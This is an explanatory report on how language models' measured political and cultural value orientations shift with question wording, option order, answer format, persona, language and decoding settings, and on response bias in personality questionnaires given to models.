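# How a language model's expressed values change with context, persona and question wording, and how many questions it takes to measure them

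## What a value orientation is and how a score is built

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from a very large body of writing to produce text by predicting the next fragment, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. For several years, researchers have asked these models value-laden questions on topics such as abortion, taxes, religion and obedience to parents, and summarized the answers as a score or a label such as "left-libertarian" or "secular". Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and find many of the scores fragile, because a model's answers often change when researchers reword the question, alter the answer format or give the model a character to play. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing which answers were averaged and what besides values influenced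 them.

### Stances and orientations

A stance is the position a model takes on one question. A value orientation is the model's average tendency along a value dimension, such as left to right or religious to secular, over a defined population of questions and settings.

A model might oppose the death penalty but favour tougher policing. Most people would place the first stance on the left and the second on the right. Suppose each left answer scores +1 and each right answer −1. If a test has eight questions about punishment and civil liberties, which the model answers from the left, and two about policing, which it answers from the right, its average score is +0.6. With five questions of each kind, the average is zero, even though the model's stances are the same. A model's orientation therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the questions.

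Real models can be liberal on some issues and conservative on others. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put questions from a large American election survey to more than 40 models. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, found a similar split in an earlier generation of models, which took left-wing stances on the environment and welfare and right-wing ones on law and order, but had no consistent preference on migration. The split may not persist in newer models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports left-leaning stances on most issues for a set of models that includes the newer OLMo 3, but only a very weak signal in either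 direction on law and order.

A moderate average is therefore ambiguous. As Aldahoul and colleagues point out, a respondent can get one by holding moderate opinions throughout, by holding none, or by holding strong opinions that cancel out. They try to capture the last case by coding each of 46 survey answers as +1 or −1 and taking the variance. But with this coding the variance equals one minus the square of the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean. Support-or-oppose answers also can't separate a mild opinion from a strong one. Their breakdown by topic is better evidence of cancelling stances.

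The choice of questions can also change the overall result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave eight leading models two sets of Swiss political questions. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that helps voters find a matching candidate, the models agreed most with the parties of the left. On 48 federal referenda, they mostly agreed with the centre and centre-right. The answer formats also differed, with four options on Smartvote and only yes or no on the referenda, so the shift doesn't measure the effect of question choice alone. The selection of questions within Smartvote mattered too, because Barmettler dropped eight budget questions whose format did not fit his analysis, and he notes that left and right often differ most sharply on fiscal items.

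Saying that a model "opposes" the death penalty is shorthand for the answers it gives and makes no claim about what goes on inside it. Aldahoul and colleagues explicitly adopt this behavioural definition. They add that a model has no single ideology apart from context, only a family of answer patterns that depend on its role and instructions. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, sets a much stricter standard for claims that go beyond a model's answers, under which a score measures an attribute only if the system really has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. An average of stances can be well defined without meeting that standard.

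### The instruments

An item is one question, statement, scenario or paired choice in a test. An instrument is a set of items and a fixed way of asking and scoring them, so the same questions with a different answer format make a different instrument.

Political tests are the most familiar kind. The Political Compass is a set of statements to agree or disagree with. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. Voting-advice questionnaires such as Smartvote cover concrete policies. Parties or candidates answer them too, so researchers can compare a model's answers with theirs instead of relying on the test's designer to decide which answers count as left.

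Value questionnaires come from psychology and sociology. In Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each. The ratings yield scores on values such as security, achievement and benevolence. Researchers use the World Values Survey, which covers national populations, to place countries, and now language models, on one scale from traditional to secular-rational values and another from survival to self-expression values.

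In a forced choice between outcomes, the language model reads many pairs of descriptions of the world and picks one from each pair. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) takes this format from earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues and fits a Thurstonian model to the choices. The Thurstonian model treats the appeal of each outcome as a number that varies from one comparison to the next, so the more reliably one outcome beats another, the further apart their fitted averages are.

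A scenario bank is a set of short situations that each end in a decision. The bank in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) has 224 scenarios, one for every combination of seven themes, four decision roles and eight facets of value. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action, so there is no correct answer.

In writing tasks, the model composes its own text, which is then scored. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), models wrote policy recommendations for the United States, and a second model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each one left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the score depends on the labelling model's judgement as well as the text.

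### One item from prompt to score

Here is an invented item in the style of Didenko and colleagues. A young woman has a place at a distant university, but her parents want her to study near home. The prompt casts the model as her adviser and gives two options: (1) respect her parents' wishes, (2) take the place. The model must reply with a number only. Option 2 is the "emancipative" answer, which the researchers count.

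The model does not produce an answer directly. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, say 0.6 for "2" and 0.4 for "1", and the software draws one of them at random. That draw is the sampled answer. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likelier option. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$ and $T$ the temperature, then

$$p_i \propto e^{z_i/T}.$$

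At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are, and about 60 per cent of runs return "2". At 0.5, the odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4, and the share rises to about 69 per cent. At 0, the software always picks the most likely option (greedy decoding), so every run should return "2".

Thirty runs at temperature 1 would estimate the 60 per cent lean with a standard error of about nine points. At temperature 0, the model would give the same answer every time, so the runs couldn't distinguish a lean of 60 to 40 from one of 99 to 1. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models thirty times per item at temperature 0, and the typical model repeated itself about 99.5 per cent of the time. The occasional differences are unsurprising, because commercial services don't guarantee identical output even at that setting.

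Lin calls high agreement between repeated runs of the same instrument test–retest reliability. It does not establish parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between differently worded versions with the same meaning. Ceron and colleagues tested the two separately. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt to see whether the majority stance was more than chance, then checked whether it held under paraphrase, negation and a reversed order of the answer labels. They counted only statements that passed every check towards a model's political profile.

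The next step, coding, turns the answers into numbers. If 27 of 30 usable answers to the university item are "2", its score is 0.9. Barmettler codes Smartvote answers as 100 for yes, 75 for "rather yes", 25 for "rather no" and 0 for no. Didenko and colleagues leave out refusals, while Barmettler codes them as the midpoint, 50. If a model refuses a quarter of a test's questions and averages 80 on the rest, its score is 80 when refusals are left out and 72.5 when they are coded as 50. When Barmettler repeated his analysis with other values for refusals, the models were still well away from the centre of the Swiss parliament.

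The researcher must also code all the items in the same direction. A yes to a higher minimum wage is a left-wing answer and a yes to longer prison sentences is a right-wing one, so the researcher reverses the numbers for one of them before averaging. Psychologists call the reversed items reverse-keyed and the others forward-keyed. The model's score on the dimension is the average of the item scores.

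### The score as a sum

Every coded answer carries more than the orientation. A simple way to keep track is to write it as a sum:

$$y = \theta + I + W + C + P + kB + \varepsilon.$$

The first term, $\theta$, is the orientation, the average that the researcher wants to know. The others are departures from it:

- $I$, the item effect, is how far this question draws answers away from that average. A model may favour a minimum wage more than it favours left-wing policies in general.
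- $W$, the wording effect, comes from the particular phrasing of the item or its instructions, among phrasings that mean the same.
- $C$, the context effect, comes from the larger task and from the model's part in it: giving advice, say, or writing a news article.
- $P$ is the effect of a persona, a character that the model has instructions to play, or of anything in the conversation that reveals who the user is or what the user thinks.
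- $B$ is response bias, a pull towards one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. The sign $k$ is +1 where that pull raises the coded score and −1 where it lowers it.
- $\varepsilon$ is run-to-run noise, the difference between answers to identical prompts.

In a made-up example, a model might have an orientation of 65 on a scale where 100 is furthest left. The minimum-wage item adds 15, blunt wording subtracts 5, a news-article setting subtracts 10, the user's earlier mention of a trade union adds 10, a habit of saying yes adds 5, and chance subtracts 5 on this run. The result is 75, or "rather yes". The total doesn't show how much each factor contributed, so researchers have to vary one factor while holding the rest fixed to find out. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the sum describes the model's tendency to answer yes over many runs, not any single reply.

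Response bias behaves differently from the item effect. On the prison-sentence item the habit of saying yes pushes the coded score down by 5 instead of up, so a test with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items cancels it, and a test with only forward-keyed items keeps all of it however long the test is. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, work with a shorter version of the sum:

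$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the raw answer of model $i$ to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale. Because the answers are raw, the sign $k_j$ applies to the trait but not to the bias. An anxious respondent should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while a respondent who merely favors high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues found that this kind of bias separated the 56 models they tested more than any trait did. It can also arise in scenario banks. In the items of Didenko and colleagues whose direction an automatic check could identify, the counted answer was nearly always option 2, and the order of the options never changed, so a model that tends to choose option 2 would appear emancipative and secular.

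The effects often depend on one another, which a plain sum ignores. The persona of a village priest may shift answers about abortion but not about tariffs, and it may shift one model's answers more than another's. Statisticians call this an interaction and add a term to the sum for each combination that matters. Hung's study suggests that these terms can be large. He tested eight models on 15 outcomes in five prompt formats, and about 88 per cent of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because it comes from a short research sprint and rests on the five models that gave enough usable answers. But the result suggests that changing the format does not shift all models the same way.

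### Two senses of "stable"

A model's level is its score, and rank order is the order of the models when sorted by score. Researchers call a measurement stable when either one stays the same, but one can stay the same while the other changes.

An effect that is the same for every model changes their scores but not their order. If three models score 40, 50 and 60 and a new decision role adds 20 points to each, they still rank in the same order. The order changes only if the effect differs between models (an interaction) or the scores are noisy. The closer the scores are, the smaller the interaction or noise needed, so two models at 60 and 61 can trade places after a rewording that hardly changes either score.

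Didenko and colleagues report something near the first case. Averaged over their twenty models, the share of counted answers was about 22 points higher when the model judged someone else's behaviour than when it acted as an agent, while the rankings in the four roles agreed more than random rankings would. Each role had its own scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the 22 points. Rankings can also agree more than random ones while individual models move a long way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first or second throughout, but T-lite, a model in the middle of the field, went from 19th place to 4th on one axis. It is unclear whether Barmettler's two instruments put models in even roughly the same order. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its left–right direction on the referenda, though with eight models the analysis could easily have missed a moderate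 link.

Which sense of stability matters depends on the claim. Saying that one model is more secular than another requires a stable rank order, but a stable level is needed to say that a model gives the secular answer seven times in ten, or to compare any model with a human population.

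## Wording, option order and answer format

Researchers can change a question's form without changing its topic. They can rephrase it, reorder or relabel the answer options, remove the options, let the model reason before it answers, change how they derive the answer from the model's probabilities, or translate the whole test. A respondent with settled values should get about the same score each time. Language models often don't, which limits how precisely anyone can interpret their scores.

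### One statement in four forms

In early 2024, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested up to ten models on several forms of the Political Compass, always at temperature zero (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). The test has 62 propositions, one of which is that sex outside marriage is usually immoral.

The first form asks for the model's opinion and lists the four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GPT-3.5 picked an option for only one of the 62 propositions in this form, so it very probably gave no usable answer to this proposition. The second form adds that the model has to pick an option "or I will lose my job" and asks for its "thoughts" on the proposition. GPT-3.5 agreed. The third form asks for its "view" instead, and GPT-3.5 disagreed.

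The fourth form removes the options and asks for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, that takes a clear stance. This made GPT-3.5 more likely to disagree. On 19 of the 62 propositions, it agreed under most multiple-choice wordings and disagreed under most free-text ones, and no proposition showed the reverse. Depending on the form, a researcher could record the same model as conservative on sexual morality, as liberal, or as expressing no view.

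### Paraphrase

The simplest way to score a paraphrase test is to count contradictions. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition and kept everything else fixed. On 23 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 agreed under one version and disagreed under another. Mistral 7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, did so on 14.

Rewording the prompt also changed the overall result. Both axes of the Political Compass run from −10 to 10, with left and libertarian at the negative ends. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions. That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own map for 2020. But this comparison overstates the usual effect of wording, because it uses extreme results from a set of ten. If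 results are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten is about three standard deviations, so a typical rewording probably moved GPT-3.5 by less than a point on either axis. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

Counting contradictions under paraphrase does not expose a model that agrees with everything, because such a model never contradicts itself. Ceron and colleagues therefore also tested negated statements. They measured the match between answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers always match, 0 when they match no more often than chance, and negative when they match less often than chance. On a sample of 50 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires, kappa under paraphrase ran from 0.52 for Llama 2 7B to 0.89 for Llama 2 70B. Six students who answered the same sample reached 0.90. A consistent respondent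 reverses its answers when the statements are negated, so kappa should approach −1. The students reached −0.69 and the best models −0.36. Llama 2 70B was about as consistent as the students under paraphrase but much less consistent under negation, so some of its consistency under paraphrase may have come from a tendency to give the same answer whatever the statement said.

*The Elusiveness of Detecting Political Bias in Language Models* (Lunardi, La Barbera and Roitero, 2024) also used positive and negative rephrasings and found that subtle changes easily shifted a model's apparent leaning. Ceron and colleagues' split by policy area is less exposed to this problem because it rests only on statements that passed every test. But this filter removes the statements that a model answers inconsistently, so the resulting profile describes the model's firmest stances and may not match its average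 over the whole questionnaire.

Ten wordings are enough to show that an answer can change but not how often it does. If 3 of 10 wordings reverse an answer, the 95 per cent interval for the true share of wordings that reverse it runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If 150 of 500 do, the interval narrows to 26 to 34 per cent. Haller, Vamvas and Jäger, in *Revisiting language models' response stability under paraphrasing*, criticized earlier work on these grounds, since most studies had used fewer than ten paraphrases per question. They tested models on many more paraphrases of the Political Compass statements, presented as forced binary choices.

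### The order and labels of the options

Models' answers also depend on an option's position in the list and the symbol that labels it. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, show that such a bias can easily be mistaken for a political view. The Political Compass does not publish its scoring rule, so they reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Under that rule, a respondent who always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about zero on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is well toward the authoritarian end.

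Researchers can correct for option order by counterbalancing, which means showing each item in both orders and averaging the answers. Suppose a model answers yes 70 per cent of the time when "yes" comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The average, 60 per cent, estimates the model's tendency to answer yes, and half the difference, 10 points, is the effect of listing "yes" first, measured from that average. Repeating the question in only one order, even a thousand times, would not reveal this effect.

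If the first option is always labelled A, testing two orders can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A. Debevc and colleagues use four arrangements: the original, one with the answer texts reversed, one with the letters reversed, and one with both reversed. A respondent that follows only position or only letters gets an average score at the centre of the compass across the four. The arrangements don't cancel out a tendency to always pick "agree", a response bias covered in the next section.

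Counterbalancing makes a central score ambiguous, because the model may have moderate views or may not be responding to the content. To distinguish these cases, Debevc and colleagues measured the share of a model's individual answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction, which would be 50 per cent by chance. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 50 per cent on both axes, so its central position is not evidence about its politics. Gemma 3 27B scored about 70 per cent.

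Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, compared option symbols with other parts of the prompt. They gave 13 open models two personality questionnaires and told them to answer as one of five personas. For each item and persona, they used five versions each of the persona description, the task instruction and the item, and five sets of option symbols, such as 1–5, A–E or I–V. Combining these gives $5^4 = 625$ prompts that should all mean the same thing.

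They compared the answers to any two prompts with the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least average movement along the scale that turns one set of answer probabilities into the other. On a five-point scale,

$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probabilities of an answer at or below point $k$. If one prompt always produces a 4, and another produces a 4 half the time and a 2 half the time, half the probability has to move two steps, so the distance is 1. If the second prompt produced a 3 instead of the 2, the distance would be 0.5. A measure that only recorded whether answers matched would treat both cases alike.

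Averaged over all pairs of the 625 prompts, answers to the main questionnaire differed by 0.50 to 1.05 steps, depending on the model. Schwager and colleagues then varied one component at a time. In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved answers further than rewording the item or the persona did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to instructions and the Llama models to symbols. For many items, these supposedly irrelevant changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of persona did.

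That last comparison depends on the personas. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may be too thin, and if the descriptions reveal little about someone's personality, switching between them should not change the answers much. The ranking of the four form components doesn't have this weakness. It suggests that the usual robustness check of paraphrasing the item a few times may test the part of the prompt that matters least.

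### Forced choice and free answers

Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass to a language model, 10 of them with prompts meant to force a choice. Without such a prompt, even the most compliant model they tested gave unusable answers to about a quarter of the propositions, and Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no usable answers. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers. The model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and argued both sides in 63, but only 6 were refusals.

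Llama 2 models complied with a plain forcing prompt but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned a lost job, while both versions of GPT-4 ignored nearly every forcing prompt. A forcing prompt therefore affects both the models' answers and which models and propositions enter the average.

Free text lets a model be neutral or ambivalent, but its answers then need classifying. In the free-text experiment described above, GPT-4's classifications matched those of human annotators almost perfectly. Among the answers that changed from multiple choice to free text, about two thirds of those on economic items moved from left to right, and most of those on social items moved from authoritarian to libertarian. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so the shift may only reflect a tendency to agree that weakens without the options, rather than views further to the right than multiple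 choice suggests.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, designed a score in which such a tendency cancels out. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, and GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each. One statement praises a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and its opposite praises a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Eleven models responded to all three versions under ten different introductions, three times each, which made 88,110 answers, nine tenths of them in free text. For the statements on each side $d$, left or right, with $A$ answers that agree, $D$ that disagree and $N$ that are neutral, the score is

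$$\text{Bias}_d = \frac{A-D}{A+D+N}, \qquad \text{total} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}.$$

The total runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 80 per cent of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest scores 0.6 for each side and zero in total.

By this measure the instruction-tuned models still leaned left, so a habit of agreeing cannot fully explain the lean. The Political Compass exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, and the scores varied considerably with the prompt. Some of that variation reflects a change in the question as well as its wording, because some introductions ask for an opinion and others ask whether the statement is true. The researchers also discarded the third of the answers that their classifier could not label with 90 per cent confidence. If many of these were hedged, the remaining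 data would make the models look more opinionated than they are.

Classification errors are probably not the main reason why formats give different results. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that mistakes by the judging model explained only a small part of the cases in which a model's stance changed with the way of asking. Weakly expressed stances were more common. A model that leans only slightly on an issue can easily change its answer when the format changes.

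### Reasoning first, and greedy decoding against sampling

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it chooses an answer can make its scores more consistent, but it can also shift them. Debevc and colleagues ran four of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with the built-in reasoning mode on and off, under six persona conditions. With reasoning on, scores varied less from prompt to prompt, and the typical standard deviation on the social axis was 56 per cent of its value with reasoning off. The average economic position also moved 0.33 points to the left. The two modes used different temperature and length settings, which may account for part of both effects.

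Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, crossed reasoning with the choice between greedy decoding and sampling. Four small models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, either with a number alone or with a justification first. He rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean squared difference from the average answers of a country's population. Between real countries, this figure ranges from 0.009 (United States and United Kingdom) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). The models' distances from the United States were:

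| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

With reasoning, Mistral is about as far from Americans as one Western country is from another when its answers are sampled, but nearly three times as far as Germans are from Iranians under greedy decoding. Sampling brought the models closer to Americans in all eight comparisons. When Libovický sampled the answers, reasoning brought three of the four models closer to Americans but doubled EuroLLM's distance. He recommends reasoning with dozens of samples, partly because it resembles ordinary use. That resemblance is a better argument than the lower distances, because being closer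 to a population doesn't show that a setup measures the model more accurately.

A model whose average answers are close to people's can still differ from them in how its answers correlate. For example, people who want a larger public role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated sessions for models, and measured the overall difference between the two grids of correlations, which he calls the self-correlation distance. It was 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and 1.62 for Mistral with reasoning and sampling, the setup that came closest to the American averages. Mistral's answers in that setup were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

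Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of wording, which matters for the paraphrase results above. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another. Sampling shows a difference of 10 percentage points, while greedy decoding gives yes every time under the first wording and no every time under the second. Debevc and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the temperature for their four largest models. Total variability stayed roughly the same, but at low temperatures less of it came from randomness between runs and more from sensitivity to the prompt. Röttger and colleagues used temperature zero, so some of the contradictions they counted may have come from small changes in probability. Such reversals are weaker evidence of a change in the model's leanings, though a user who sees only one answer still gets the opposite one when the wording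 changes.

### Language

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. Language was one of the strongest influences on the result, often shifting it by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point axes. Yet a model told to answer as a left-libertarian stayed closer to that region than to the authoritarian right in every language. Less common languages such as Slovenian and Persian moved scores about as much as widely used ones such as French and German. Debevc and colleagues conclude that the models apply much the same political outlook in every language, with some drift, instead of adopting the outlook of each language's speakers.

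*Large Means Left* (2025) compared German statements with English translations. Translation changed scores more than a model's release date did, but in a less consistent direction. Translation also changes the phrasing, so comparing one German version with one English version can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translator's word choices. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) is better designed to separate them, with 11 paraphrases of each statement in each of 14 languages.

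### Noise against differences between models

A shift of half a point matters a great deal if models differ by half a point and very little if they differ by five. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on measures of cultural alignment and, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) recount in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found problems with stability, with generalizing from some questions to others, and with steering models towards a particular culture. Nguyen and Ahmad object that this work treats instability as a single phenomenon. They separate the noise into two parts and compare both with the differences between models:

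$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

For one model and one question, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the answers over ten runs of the same prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the prompt. The denominator of the noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If the NSR is above 1, asking once isn't enough to reliably distinguish the model from the group average.

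Nguyen and Ahmad applied this to 12 models and the ten survey questions used to map countries on the traditional–secular and survival–self-expression scales. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question, and reached 5.56 in the worst case. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.11. Under neutral instructions, every model that they could place still fell in the self-expression half. As with the Political Compass, the models' broad direction was more stable than their exact position.

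The 42 per cent failure rate depends on which models were tested and how the ratio was calculated. The signal is the spread among these 12 models, so adding a model with extreme answers would lower every model's noise-to-signal ratio without making any model's answers more consistent. Adding the two standard deviations, instead of combining them as independent errors, gives the highest possible ratio. The failure rate also applies only to a single administration of the test. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, and a later section covers how to divide a fixed number of questions among the prompts.

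### Whether larger models are steadier

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, so the problem may fade as models grow. Ceron and colleagues found support for this among models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they changed the instructions in six ways, Llama 2 7B kept the same stance on 36 per cent of statements and Llama 2 70B on 75 per cent. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models at least as consistent under paraphrase as a group of 81 people. This more favourable result may be partly due to the questions, which included uncontroversial topics such as national parks. Chat models were much more consistent on these than on topics such as euthanasia, and the Political Compass consists largely of contentious propositions.

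Among newer models, larger ones are not consistently steadier. In Schwager and colleagues' study, the average displacement between equivalent prompts fell from 0.82 to 0.58 steps as Llama models grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 as Ministral models grew from 3 to 14 billion. The larger of two Gemma 4 models was also less steady than the smaller. *Whose Side Are You On?* reports that consistency did not increase with size in most of the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. The researchers had expected it to, and the models they could run themselves may have been too small to show the trend.

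Very small models can look steady because they ignore the question. Llama 3.2 1B's answers hardly changed when Schwager and colleagues varied certain components of the prompt, but they hardly changed with the persona either. Larger models respond more to the content of an item and can also be more sensitive to its phrasing. Debevc and colleagues found a clear example of the first effect in Gemma 3, where the share of left-leaning answers to economic questions rose from 50 per cent in the smallest model to 71 per cent in the largest. Language, instructions and option order still affected the result.

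Most of these tests cover only open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Nguyen and Ahmad also tested GPT-4o, which exceeded their noise threshold on six of the ten questions, so large commercial models can be unstable too. *Measuring LLMs sensitivity to paraphrased opinion prompt* tested five widely used models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each and found DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most stable. Models differ enough in these tests that it is better to measure each one's stability directly than to infer it from size or release date.

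## What questionnaires written for people pick up in a model

Averaging over wordings and option orders reduces errors caused by a question's form, but it does not remove a bias that shifts the score in the same direction on every item. Many tests of models' values are questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people, and their scoring rules assume that a high score reflects the content of the items. A language model can score high simply because it tends to choose high numbers. Even a model that responds to the content can behave quite differently outside the questionnaire.

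### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models 29 personality and risk instruments. Five measure the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with 300 items rated from 1 to 5. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, partly through self-descriptions and partly through tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Each model counted as one respondent and, in the main analysis, answered each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero. For comparison, the researchers used existing answers from 20,993 people to the personality items and from 1,507 people to the risk instruments.

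Their response model is the short formula introduced earlier:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

As before, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ the response bias, $m$ the midpoint of the scale and $k_j$ the sign of the item's keying. Averaging over many items makes the noise $\varepsilon$ negligible. The respondent's mean raw answers to the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are then

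$$\bar R_{f,i} = \theta_i + b_i, \qquad \bar R_{r,i} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i.$$

A stronger trait raises the first mean and lowers the second, while a stronger bias raises both. Across respondents, the constant $2m$ has no effect and the cross terms cancel, so the covariance of the two means is

$$\text{Cov}(\bar R_f, \bar R_r) = \text{Cov}(\theta + b,\; -\theta + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2.$$

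The covariance is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are also independent, both means have the variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between them gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

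In people, the correlations ran from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between respondents. In the models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. The correlations were still +0.55 to +0.74 after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item. Dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation made little difference, so errors in handling negation alone do not explain the result.

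These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one score. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally agreeable, the trait variance would be close to zero, and even a small bias would account for most of the differences. This explains part of the contrast with people, because the models' estimated traits lay close together, near the midpoint of the scale. But their biases also varied widely, with some models leaning towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general eagerness to agree is an unlikely explanation.

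### Why a longer test can make things worse

Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to every item. On a ten-item anxiety scale with only forward-keyed items, it scores 4 and looks anxious. On a balanced scale, the five forward-keyed items score 4 and the five reverse-keyed ones score 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is 3, the midpoint. The two raw means also allow a researcher to estimate both quantities:

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f - \bar R_r) = 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4-4) = 3, \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar R_f + \bar R_r) - m = \tfrac{1}{2}(4+4) - 3 = 1.$$

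More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

$$\theta + (1-2p)\,b.$$

This model's score is one point too high with no reversed items, 0.4 points too high with three in ten reversed, and correct with half reversed. The number of items does not appear in the formula because it affects only the noise. If the model's answers averaged 4 and varied from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.8, a ten-item forward-keyed scale would give a 95 per cent interval of about 3.5 to 4.5. With 160 items, the interval would narrow to about 3.9 to 4.1, but it would still be centred on 4 when the trait is 3.

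The choice of items can therefore produce almost any profile for a strongly biased model. When Meyer and colleagues scored the same models separately on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the two profiles often disagreed, and the gap was larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales. Tasks were no less prone to bias than self-descriptions. For example, if the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will appear to seek risk.

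### What internal consistency leaves open

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items give consistent results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For $n$ items whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar r$ with one another, once the reverse-keyed items have been recoded, the standardized version is

$$\alpha = \frac{n\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\bar r}.$$

Alpha approaches 1 when respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, and psychologists conventionally ask for at least 0.70. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 give an alpha of 0.94. This calculation uses the Spearman–Brown formula, which the report uses again later to work out how long a test needs to be.

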